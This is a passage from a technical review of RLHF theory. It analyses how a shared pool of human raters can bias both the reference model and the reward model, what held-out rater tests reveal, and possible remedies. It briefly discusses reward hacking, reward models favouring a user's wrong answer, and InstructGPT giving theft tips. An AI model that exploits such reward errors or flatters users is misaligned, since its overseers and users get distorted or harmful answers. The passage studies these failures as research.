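where D is the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data. The coverage factor C is 1 if the policy produces the same distribution, and grows as the policy favours answers that were rare in the data. To prove the bound, Tang and colleagues rewrite the average over the policy's answers as a weighted average over the training data, then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

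They treat the reference model as fixed and assume that it, or a mixture of models, also produced the answers for comparison. The reward bound doesn't require the reference model's errors to be independent of the reward model's, so it remains true with a shared rater pool. It even describes the effect of a shared error well in the example with two equally good answers, if the even anchor and two others each supply the answers for comparison:

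| Anchor gives the overrated answer | C | √(E_D[e²]) | Limit | Actual average error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 1.42 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The coverage factor alone ranks the three anchors in the wrong order, because the policy moves least from the worst one. The squared error corrects the ranking only if someone measures it against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues say preference labels typically do not reveal directly. If all the raters overrate the same answer by 0.5, a reward model that matches them perfectly will seem to have no error, and the calculated limit will be zero for all three anchors.

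The understatement can be large even when developers detect some error. Suppose C = 2 and they measure a squared error of 0.01, which gives a limit of 2 × √0.01 = 0.2. Suppose there is also an unseen common error whose square is 0.04. If it is uncorrelated with the measured error, the correct limit is 2 × √0.05, or about 0.45. If the two are perfectly correlated, the limit is 0.6. These are large amounts on the scale from 0 to 1 that Tang and colleagues use for rewards.

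The full bound adds a sampling error from testing on a finite number of prompts and a clipping error from capping extreme log-probability ratios in the KL penalty. For a fixed policy, with β = 0.1, a cap of 5, δ = 0.05 and one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, the sampling error is at most 0.059. A million prompts would reduce this limit to 0.006 but would not change the reward term.

Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version for policies that developers choose after seeing the test results. It requires a prior over model parameters that is independent of the test prompts and of the answers sampled for them. The prior can come from the same raters as the reward model. Choosing the best of M checkpoints contributes ln M nats of KL, just as choosing one of 1,000 answers contributed ln 1,000 above. This KL appears only in the sampling error, so even a perfect prior would not reduce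 the reward term.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) avoid rater error by assuming that the true rewards are available. They also assume a fixed reference model and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that, if the prompts cover those features well enough, the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

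The method measures how much the result would change if one prompt were different. It keeps the reference model fixed when the prompt changes, so an anchor trained on those prompts would need a separate argument. One way to avoid that problem is to use different questions for demonstrations and reinforcement learning, as WebGPT did. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the demonstrations, because the true reward contains no rater error for the anchor to share. If developers use a learned reward instead, a result of this kind can show at most that the policy approaches the best policy for that reward.

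*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) covers learning from comparisons. It assumes that the reference model, or a combination of several, generates pairs of answers, and that a true preference model determines how likely a rater is to choose each one. The paper proves that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the set of candidate reward functions is finite, rewards are bounded and a coverage condition holds, then the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The shortfall in reward alone shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

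The constants are large. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 1, a coverage constant of 2, 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the penalised shortfall after n comparisons is about 138,000/n, so it falls below 1 only after about 138,000 comparisons. The bound goes to zero as n grows, but only relative to the reward behind the raters' choices, and it has no term for a difference between that reward and the one users need. The setup also assumes that the reference model comes before the comparisons, so it does not cover an anchor made from the same comparisons.

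### False bounds and true bounds with the wrong number

An anchor that has adapted to random noise in the reward data affects these guarantees differently from a mistake that all raters share. For McAllester's bound, the second column of the table refers to a prior that depends on the sample.

| Guarantee | Anchor depends on the noise | All raters share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Change-of-measure inequality | True | True, but raters' labels understate the exponential average |
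| Noise bound | Can be false | Can be false without a term for the mistake |
| McAllester's bound | Can be false | True for agreement with the raters |
| Tang and colleagues' reward bound | True | True, but raters' labels understate the squared error |
| Li and colleagues' bound | No noise, since the rewards are true | Assumed not to happen |
| Multiple-reference bounds | Not covered | True for the raters' own preferences |

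When noise makes a bound false, developers can often repair it without collecting new labels by measuring KL from a model that existed before the comparisons. The KL is larger, so the guarantee is weaker, but it is true. If the raters share a mistake, neither measuring KL from a different model nor collecting more labels from the same raters reveals how large the mistake is. In the example from Tang and colleagues' bound, a developer who used such labels would report a limit of 0.2 instead of 0.45, even though every step of the proof was correct.

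## Can held-out raters show how large the shared error is?

Held-out raters can show how far their judgements differ from those of the raters who supplied the training data, but not how wrong both groups are. The published tests, none of which changed who wrote the demonstrations, are reassuring about habits peculiar to a few contractors but provide little evidence about mistakes that come from shared instructions or that most people make.

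### What InstructGPT's tests found

Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups of about eight people. They trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by contractors in the group left out.

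A drop of 2.8 points is small. If each group had strong habits of its own, a reward model trained on the other four would have done much worse on it. Some of the drop could be ordinary overfitting, if the 72.4 per cent includes comparisons from the training data.

The researchers also hired a separate team that supplied no training data. This team came from the same vendors but took no screening test, so the researchers had not selected its members for agreeing with them. It still strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the training contractors did. The preference therefore didn't come only from hiring people who shared the researchers' taste.

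The held-out raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the training contractors. Their higher agreement does not mean they were more accurate, because agreement also rises when raters make the same mistake.

TruthfulQA offers some reassurance from outside the preference ratings too. It is a set of questions that tend to elicit common human falsehoods from models. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to them about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Any false beliefs the contractors shared did not cancel the gains that training produced on these questions.

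### What the tests left unchanged

All five groups of contractors passed the same screening, followed the same instructions and used the same chat room. If an instruction led every group to reward hedging, a reward model trained on four groups would accurately predict the fifth group's preference for hedging. The accuracy gap between the four groups and the fifth could therefore be zero even if the shared error was large.

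The held-out team removed the effect of screening, but it presumably worked from evaluation instructions written by the same researchers. Its overall preferences could also hide an error that affects only a few prompts. The training contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 71 per cent of the time to a GPT-3 that had examples in its prompt to help it follow instructions. If the contractors' taste for hedging had decided the winner on 5 per cent of prompts, and the held-out raters did not share it, the held-out raters would still prefer InstructGPT at least 66 per cent of the time. That is a clear win, and it is hard to distinguish from 71 per cent when the margin of error is 4 points.

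The main baseline in these evaluations had also learned from the same contractors. Ouyang and colleagues report how often raters preferred each model to a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. If this baseline and InstructGPT both hedged because the contractors had hedged in their demonstrations, the hedging would give raters no reason to prefer one over the other.

Neither test changed who wrote the demonstrations. When the researchers left a group out of the reward data, its demonstrations had still helped train the models whose answers the other groups ranked. The held-out team judged finished models. The researchers came closest to testing a different reference model when they measured the KL penalty from the original GPT-3, which had not been trained on any demonstrations. They report similar results, but they were trying to recover lost performance on public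 language benchmarks and did not examine the contractors' errors.

### Pools that label the same answers differently

Few public datasets allow a comparison between rater pools, because most lack several identifiable raters per item. Jha (2026) found two that do in *Whose Gold?*. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, so Jha's main analysis keeps only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent.

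The other dataset is MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark where its authors and recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5 per cent and picked opposite winners on 8.5 per cent.

These figures do not show that the pools have different standards, since two pairs of raters from a single pool would sometimes disagree too. InstructGPT's contractors, any two of whom agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, give a rough idea of how often. That agreement rate would result if every comparison split the team 84 to 16, in which case two pairs would pick opposite winners in about 7 per cent of the comparisons where the raters within each pair agreed. If the team was instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, the figure would be about 12 per cent. Jha's 9.2 per cent falls between the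 two.

The models' win rates are better evidence of a systematic difference between the pools. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed them by about 2 points (a standard deviation of 1.9). Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so by a rough calculation random disagreement would change its win rate by only about 1 point. The pools probably have somewhat different standards.

Despite this difference, the six models ranked the same under both pools' labels, partly because most of them were far apart. But two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38 per cent chance that they would swap places. For ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change places is 86 per cent.

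InstructGPT's test with held-out raters was similarly easy to pass, since it compared only a handful of models, with large gaps between the best and the worst. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, on which the pools disagree much more. Jha expects this disagreement to affect reward models but did not train any. The random part of the disagreement would largely average out.

An AI judge would not be neutral between two pools. Jha tested three, and all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. They also reversed their choice on 24 to 45 per cent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

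Agreement between different pools is also hard to interpret. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou et al., 2024) reports that human annotators matched domain experts about 70 per cent of the time, and AI annotators about 64 per cent. The human figure is close to the 72.6 per cent agreement within InstructGPT's labelling team. Annotators and experts may have similar standards because both are right, or because they make similar mistakes.

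### Reward models that favour related models

Researchers can also look for overlap between a reward model and an anchor without raters, by testing whether the reward model overrates answers from related models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had many reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Because the answers differed in quality, they compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu (the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned versions of Llama) ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did.

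Reward models trained on Tulu's preference comparisons favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork dataset did. Malik and colleagues point out that the Tulu comparisons included answers from Tulu's fine-tuned model, which is the usual anchor when developers train Tulu further. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so a reward model can come to favour the anchor's style even if no human rater contributed to both models.

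The effect seems to be modest. *One Bias After Another* measured how strongly five reward models' scores depended on whether an answer was typical of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or about 1 per cent of the variation in how the answers ranked. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, and some were negative, meaning the reward model penalised that language model's style.

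Using a reward model closely related to the model being trained also has benefits. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with different reward models. Its average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to about 60 with decent reward models that were built on Tulu and trained on Tulu's comparisons. It reached only 54.5 to 56.4 with reward models built on Llama Instruct, even though these scored highest on the reward model benchmark and shared a base model with Tulu. If researchers changed the model family while comparing shared and separate rater pools, they could mistake this effect for an effect of the raters.

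### How many independent labels does a pool provide?

InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,207 prompts, but these were not 33,207 independent pieces of evidence, because each contractor judged hundreds of them. (The comparisons for a single prompt are even less independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so it is safer to count prompts.)

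Suppose the error in each label has two parts, one that stays the same for a given rater and one that varies from label to label. The intraclass correlation ρ is the rater part's share of the total variance σ². *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) writes it as the variance between raters divided by the sum of the variances between and within them. If K raters each provide m labels, so that n = Km, the variance of the average error is

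ρσ²/K + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For n independent labels it would be σ²/n. The pool's labels are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The divisor is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample people in clusters. For InstructGPT, m is about 830, so even a small ρ makes a large difference. The last column below puts the effective number of labels into McAllester's bound with a KL of 20 nats between distributions over rules and δ = 0.05.

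| ρ | Independent labels | Limit on the gap between sample and new data |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33,207 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 3,570 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 780 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 0.19 |

The last column is only a guide, because McAllester's proof assumes independent examples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise says of another formula that the design effect describes variance, so using the effective sample size for anything else is a first-order heuristic.

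Collecting more labels from the same people barely helps. At ρ = 0.05, labels from 40 contractors are worth at most 40/0.05 = 800 independent labels. Doubling the number of labels they produce would raise the effective number from about 780 to 790, whereas spreading the original number of labels over 80 contractors would raise it to about 1,530.

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured". It would also vary by behaviour. For example, contractors may differ little in how often they choose the answer on the left, but a lot in how often they choose the hedged one. Geva and colleagues found that writers leave recognisable traces, which suggests that ρ is above zero for at least some habits in demonstrations.

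*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared error among AI judges. The errors of its nine judges, drawn from seven model families, overlapped so much that the judges were worth about two independent votes. By Kish's formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. The paper counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so any mistake by that majority counted as correct.

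A pool can have a low ρ and still be inaccurate. If all 40 contractors overrate hedging by the same amount, the error creates no variation between them and adds nothing to ρ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this distinction when they suggest that distressing work might change what raters prefer, although they have no direct evidence that it has done so in RLHF. If a fraction f of labels comes from distressed raters, and distress changes their probability of choosing an answer by δ, the average probability changes by fδ whatever the value of ρ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, which a reward model would learn as a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 3.3.

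One could instead treat a whole pool as a single cluster and ask how well it represents all the pools the developers might have hired. If the correlation within pools were 0.05, no number of labels from one pool would give more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent ones. But developers cannot estimate that correlation from one pool, because they have no other pool to compare it with.

### Why a pool cannot reveal its own common error

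The same difficulty remains even with unlimited labels. Let b(x, y) be an error that every rater in the pool makes about answer y to prompt x, and consider two possibilities:

1. The true reward is r*, and the raters judge by r* + b.
2. The true reward is r* + b, and the raters judge by it without error.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is the same in both cases:

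σ([r*(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁)] − [r*(x, y₂) + b(x, y₂)])

Any set of labels is therefore as likely under one possibility as under the other, so no statistical test on the labels can tell the two apart. For example, if raters choose the hedged pumpkin answer 73 per cent of the time, it may deserve 1 point more than the direct answer, or it may deserve 1 point less and gain 2 points from the raters' shared error.

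Adding the pool's demonstrations does not help measure the shared error. The reference model's log-probabilities equal log π° + a, which could mean that the ideal reference model is π° and the demonstrators' error is a, or that the reference model is already ideal. A conflict between a pool's demonstrations and its comparisons would be a warning sign, but agreement would not show that either was right.

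If a held-out pool has its own common error b′, comparing the two pools shows only the difference b − b′, apart from a constant for each prompt. Suppose the training raters overrate hedged answers by 0.5 and the held-out raters overrate them by 0.4. The comparison shows a difference of 0.1 and misses the other 0.4 of the training raters' error. If the pools' errors were unrelated, the typical difference between them would roughly indicate the size of each, but the errors are probably related when both pools follow the same instructions or come from the same vendors.

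Developers can learn more about the shared error if they make an assumption about the true reward. For example, if they assume that length has no value in itself, they can treat any preference for longer answers of otherwise equal quality as an error. But the conclusion is only as good as the assumption, and longer answers are sometimes better.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods from psychological testing to find out whether groups of raters understand a criterion such as "helpful" differently. One method, differential item functioning, checks whether particular questions work differently in different groups. These methods could reveal an instruction that two pools interpret differently, but probably not one that every pool misreads the same way.

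Verified answers can show which judgement is right, because they do not depend on what the pool prefers. *One Bias After Another* used questions with known answers to test whether reward models favour a user's mistaken answer. For each reward model, it kept only the questions that the model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it on 24 to 63 per cent of these questions. A held-out pool that also liked agreement with the user might have approved of many of those choices.

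Verification works best for questions of fact, such as whether the pumpkin explodes. For tone and style, developers have to choose a standard before they can verify answers.

### An experiment with two crossed pools

To isolate the effect of sharing a pool, researchers could have two rater pools each write demonstrations and make comparisons for the same prompts. They would train a reference model and a reward model on each pool's data, then train a policy with each of the four pairings of reference model and reward model. In two of those pairings, both models would come from the same pool. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind.

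An invented example shows what a test with held-out raters could detect. Suppose that without rater errors the policy would give a wrong answer 4.7 per cent of the time, both before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose also that each rater pool has a blind spot on a different tenth of the prompts. On those prompts, the pool's demonstrations multiply the odds of a wrong answer by 4.5, and its comparisons multiply them by another 4.5.

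With separate pools, the mistakes fall on two different tenths of the prompts, and the policy is wrong 7.4 per cent of the time overall. With a shared pool, they fall on the same tenth, where the odds rise about 20-fold, and the overall figure is 9.3 per cent. The policy with the shared pool also moves further from its anchor. Raising β until all four policies have the same KL brings its errors down to 8.2 per cent:

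| | Pool A compares | Pool B compares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pool A writes | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Pool B writes | 7.4% | 8.2% |

The effect of sharing is the average for the two shared policies minus the average for the two separate policies, which is 0.8 points. This comparison is fair even if one pool has better judges or writers, because either would improve one shared policy and one separate policy by similar amounts.

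A mistake that both pools make would also largely disappear from this difference, since it affects all four policies. Checking against the verified answers would still reveal it as a high error rate throughout the table, but not all of that error would come from raters. Yan and colleagues built a small example with eight prompts and eight possible answers. Every label was correct, but the reward model still learned some wrong scores because the comparisons covered too few of the answers.

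The researchers should also record how much each reward model overrates its policy's answers. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the losses in true reward from the anchor and the reward model add up, so swapping the pools between tasks would not change the average quality of the four policies, and the table would show no effect of sharing. The overrating would still differ, because it depends on the covariance between the anchor error and the reward error.

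The researchers would need to match the policies on KL from their own anchors, because that is the KL developers limit. But a bad anchor can make a policy look closer to the pretrained model than it is, so they should also report each policy's KL from the pretrained model that all four started from.

Malik and colleagues' results on related models suggest further precautions. All the reward models should start from the same pretrained model, one that hasn't been trained on either pool's demonstrations. Both pools should judge the same answers, with equal numbers from each reference model. Otherwise a reward model might score one reference model's answers higher because their style is familiar, regardless of who made the comparisons.

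The choice of pools determines which errors the experiment can find. Splitting one team at random would test only individual habits, which InstructGPT's five-group test suggests are fairly weak. Hiring from different vendors or countries would also test habits that whole groups share. To test the instructions, researchers could keep the same people and use two guidelines, giving writers and judges the same one in some runs and different ones in others. Results from two pools apply only to those pools, so researchers would need to test several pairs before generalising.

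The experiment would also provide the missing estimate of ρ. Verified answers matter for this estimate too, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows. It measured correlation among repeated AI judgements separately for correct and incorrect answers, because mixing the two makes an accurate judge's errors look highly correlated. The same would happen with human raters who are usually right.

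Detecting a difference of 0.8 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 10,000 verified prompts per policy, or fewer if all four policies answered the same prompts. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, and programs checked the answers to only 160 of them. Its labels for factual accuracy come from two language models that had to agree, so any mistake both models make could go undetected.

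## What would make the anchor more independent, and at what cost?

Developers can use different prompts, labels, raters, vendors or written instructions for the two datasets. They can also take the anchor from somewhere else, or keep it and correct the reward. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these remedies reduces the errors that come from a shared rater pool, so we can only infer their benefits from theory and from experiments run for other purposes.

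### Different data from the same people

The easiest remedy is to let each label influence only one of the two models. InstructGPT already did this, because no comparison influenced its final anchor. A developer who makes the anchor from preferred answers, as some users of DPO do, could fine-tune it on half the comparisons and keep the other half for preference training, so that the two stages would not share the raters' random mistakes. But halving the comparisons increases the random error in each estimated reward gap by about 41 per cent (a factor of √2). The raters' preferences would also still count twice, because both halves contain them.

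Developers could also make sure that nobody judges answers to a prompt for which they wrote the demonstration. If a contractor wrongly believes that cannonballs bounce off pumpkins, a colleague would then judge the pumpkin answers. Contractors could still do both jobs, so this requires little more than bookkeeping. It protects only against mistakes tied to a single prompt. A habit such as hedging could still influence both the reference model and the reward model, because it appears on many prompts and both models generalise from one prompt to another.

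### Different people

If different raters supply the data for the reference model and the reward model, no one rater's habits affect both. But splitting an existing team leaves fewer raters for each model, so their individual habits average out less well.

Suppose each contractor's habits shift both the rewards implied by their judgments and the log-probabilities of a model trained on their writing, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose these habits also carry over perfectly from writing to judging. The earlier formula for normally distributed errors gives an average reward error of Cov(a, e) + Var(e)/β. If K contractors do both tasks, their habits add 0.25/K to both the covariance and the variance.

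| Arrangement | Average reward error at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 40 contractors do both tasks | 0.013 | 0.069 |
| 20 write and 20 others judge | 0.013 | 0.125 |
| 40 write and 40 others judge | 0.006 | 0.063 |
| 80 contractors do both tasks | 0.006 | 0.034 |

At β = 0.1, dividing the team of 40 between the two tasks nearly doubles the error. Hiring a second team of 40 for one task reduces it by only 9 per cent, while letting all 80 people do both tasks halves it.

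The comparison would favour separation more if writing habits were larger. An answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so a habit could shift it by several nats. With habits ten times as large, dividing the team of 40 breaks even at β = 0.1, but would still do more harm than good at the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used. Their test with five groups of contractors also suggests that personal habits are fairly weak.

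### Privacy for whole raters

Developers who keep one team could instead limit each contractor's influence on the anchor. Differential privacy provides such a limit, and Dziugaite and Roy's theorem gives a valid bound for priors chosen this way. But most of the benefit depends on protecting all of a contractor's labels together.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method that protects one label at a time. It keeps each choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and reverses it otherwise. At ε = 0.01 it keeps only 50.25 per cent of choices. If raters preferred the hedged pumpkin answer 73 per cent of the time, the recorded labels would favour it by just 50.1 to 49.9. (Developers who hold the true labels could add noise later, to totals, and lose less information.)

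Even a setting this strict does little to limit the influence of a contractor's habits, since an ε of 0.01 per prompt adds up to about 8.3 across one InstructGPT contractor's roughly 830 prompts. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) covers this case by requiring that the output change only slightly when all of one user's labels change. Privacy for single labels is the special case in which each user provides only one label.

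Dziugaite and Roy's theorem assumes independent examples. Labels from one contractor are not independent, so each contractor has to count as one example. The table applies the theorem with δ = 0.05 and a KL of 20 nats between distributions over rules.

| What counts as one example | Number | ε for each | Limit on the gap between sample and expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A label | 33,207 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
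| A contractor | 40 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| A contractor | 40 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| A contractor | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The first limit is wrong because it treats the labels as independent, and the second is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. An ε of 0.1 for each contractor would require an ε of about 0.00012 for each label, and the result would still be weak with only 40 contractors. Privacy also doesn't correct mistakes the contractors share.

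### Different vendors and instructions

Hiring raters from two vendors can remove habits that come from one vendor's recruitment or training. Writing two sets of instructions can remove mistakes that come from the wording or examples of a single guide. Neither change removes errors that most people make, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident.

Two guides are also harder to maintain than one. Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions throughout the project, partly because some passages were confusing or inconsistent. With two guides, each such correction could introduce a new difference between the teams.

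The more serious risk is that the two models will be trained toward different aims. InstructGPT offered tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to putting helpfulness first in training. Their instructions for evaluation set different priorities.

Suppose the writers had followed the evaluation instructions and the judges had followed the training instructions. If the resulting anchor refused such requests 90 per cent of the time and the judges preferred the tips by 1 point, the best policy would refuse 55 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and almost never at β = 0.02. Neither guide specifies a model that refuses about half the time. A developer looking at the labels could not tell whether one team had made a mistake or both had followed their instructions.

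A compromise would be to have two people separately write guides from one agreed statement of aims. Their accidental choices of emphasis and examples would differ, but any mistake in the aims would affect both datasets.

### An anchor from pretraining

According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers almost always use the initial fine-tuned model as the anchor. The pretrained model is an obvious alternative because no rater wrote demonstrations for it.

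Ouyang and colleagues write that switching InstructGPT's anchor to GPT-3 "gives similar results", but the comparison was narrow. They trained their smallest, 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the anchor at a range of KL coefficients, to see whether a stronger KL penalty would restore lost benchmark performance. They measured the learned reward and the scores on two reading comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD. Even at a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the usual value, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

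"Similar results" therefore means that a stronger penalty failed to solve the benchmark problem with either anchor. Ouyang and colleagues report no human ratings for the swap, and the reward model was still trained on the same contractors' judgments, so it would have scored their shared mistakes as successes. The policy also presumably still started from the model fine-tuned on their demonstrations. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a pretrained anchor helps keep the contractors' errors out of the policy.

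InstructGPT's final version had a second anchor that did not depend on raters. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded the model for assigning high probability to samples of its original pretraining text. This recovered much of the lost benchmark performance without greatly changing the contractors' preferences, but it doubled the training time. It constrains how the model continues ordinary text, so it has little effect on whether the model hedges when answering a question.

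A pretrained anchor can also be inaccurate, even if it is independent of the raters. GPT-3's answer to the pumpkin question was that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets, though Ouyang and colleagues note that they had not prompted it to act as a question-answering system. The anchor would also remain somewhat correlated with the reward error, because raters tend to prefer typical text.

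### Averaging several anchors

Developers need not choose a single anchor. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* considers a policy trained with a penalty for each of several anchors π₁, π₂ and so on:

E[r̂(x, y)] − β Σ αᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergences shows that the weighted sum contains the anchors only through Σ αᵢ log πᵢ. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, it therefore equals the KL from one combined anchor, which is a weighted geometric mean:

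π̄(y | x) = Π πᵢ(y | x)^αᵢ / F(x)

Here F(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is then proportional to π̄ · exp(r̂/β), as with a single anchor. An earlier method replaced the objective with a lower bound, which led to a harmonic mean instead.

On a log scale, the combined anchor's error is Σ αᵢaᵢ plus a per-prompt constant, and its covariance with the reward error is the same weighted average of the separate covariances. If one of two anchors shares raters with the reward model and the other's errors are unrelated to the reward's, equal weights give half the first anchor's covariance.

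In the example of two equally good answers, the shared pool's anchor gave the overrated one 70 per cent of the time, and training raised this to 95 per cent. Averaging that anchor with one that gives each answer half the time lowers the figures to 60 per cent before training and 92 per cent after. The gain is small because, at β = 0.25, most of the bias toward the overrated answer comes from the reward.

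Averaging anchors reduces their error only if they make different mistakes. If two anchors have equally large errors with correlation c, averaging them with equal weights leaves (1 + c)/2 of the error variance, which is half if the errors are uncorrelated and all of it if they are identical. If the errors are uncorrelated but one anchor's are more than about 1.7 times as large as the other's, equal weights are worse than using the better anchor alone. Developers could choose better weights if they knew the sizes of the errors, but measuring them would require an ideal reference model.

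A geometric mean also nearly eliminates any answer that one of the anchors almost never gives. Suppose one anchor gives the direct pumpkin answer a probability of 40 per cent and the other gives it 0.01 per cent. With equal weights, the combined anchor gives it 0.8 per cent. This is useful when the rare answer is bad, but it also suppresses a correct answer that one pool would never write.

The paper also solves the problem with the KL divergences reversed, as KL(πᵢ ‖ π). The combined anchor π̄ is then an ordinary average, which would give the direct answer a probability of 20 per cent. The best policy is β · π̄(y | x)/(Z(x) − r̂(x, y)), where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy keeps answers that only one pool would write, both good and bad. The paper has no experiments, so it is unknown how either version behaves with real rater pools.

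The main cost of a second anchor of the same kind would be collecting about 13,000 more demonstrations from other people, rather than computing power. Fine-tuning InstructGPT's largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), compared with 60 for reinforcement learning and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

### Resetting or dropping the anchor

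Some recent experiments have changed the anchor to improve training, and their results do not favour independence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes periodically replacing the anchor with the current policy. If training fully converges each time, the policy after i rounds is the same as one trained with the original anchor and a coefficient of β/i. The paper therefore compared these resets with gradually reducing β while keeping the original anchor. Reducing β worked better than leaving it fixed, and resets worked best. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near answers on which the reward model had proved reliable in the previous round.

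However, a reset makes the anchor depend more on the reward model. The new anchor's error is a + e/β, so its covariance with the reward error rises from Cov(a, e) to Cov(a, e) + Var(e)/β. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, one reset at β = 1 raises the covariance from 0.6 to 1.6. Results in the experiments could still improve because resets also help training reach high-reward answers, and because the reward model was mostly right about which answers were better. The experiments are not evidence that resets are safe for answers that the raters themselves overrate.

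Dropping the anchor removes its error, but also removes the limit on the reward error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises reward with no penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Whether this causes trouble depends on the reward. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports only small differences from removing the KL penalty when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. Without the penalty, ordinary training raised the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5 to 54.0 per cent. But the reward came partly from checking whether final answers were correct, so there was little rater error to exploit.

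The KL penalty mattered for InstructGPT, whose reward came from human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### Correcting the reward for each rater

If the anchor stays the same, developers can try to reduce the reward error instead. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for differences in how people use a rating scale. One rater may give nearly everything between 60 and 80 points out of 100, while another uses the whole scale. For each rater, the method fits a straight line that converts the reward model's score into that rater's score. It then pulls the line's slope and offset toward the average for all raters. A rater's own slope gets the weight

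τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of slopes between raters and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Someone with few ratings has a large V and ends up close to the average.

Raj tested the method on ratings from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset. Using a single line for everyone to predict new ratings gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines toward the average reduced it to 23.3, an overall improvement of 8.6 per cent. The improvement on a dataset of harm ratings was 9.7 per cent. The method needs about five ratings from each person to be useful, and it made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of raters. It also failed badly with some other base models.

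These gains would do little to correct an error that raters share. Most of the improvement came from the offset, which adds the same amount to the scores of both answers in a comparison and so cancels out. Accuracy on pairs of answers stayed unchanged at 68.34 per cent, because adjusting scores along a rising line never changes which of two answers scores higher. If every rater overrates hedging, the method pulls them toward an average that overrates it too. It can also strengthen the majority's mistakes, because it removes most of what distinguishes raters from small groups who have given few ratings.

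### Removing a known bias from the reward

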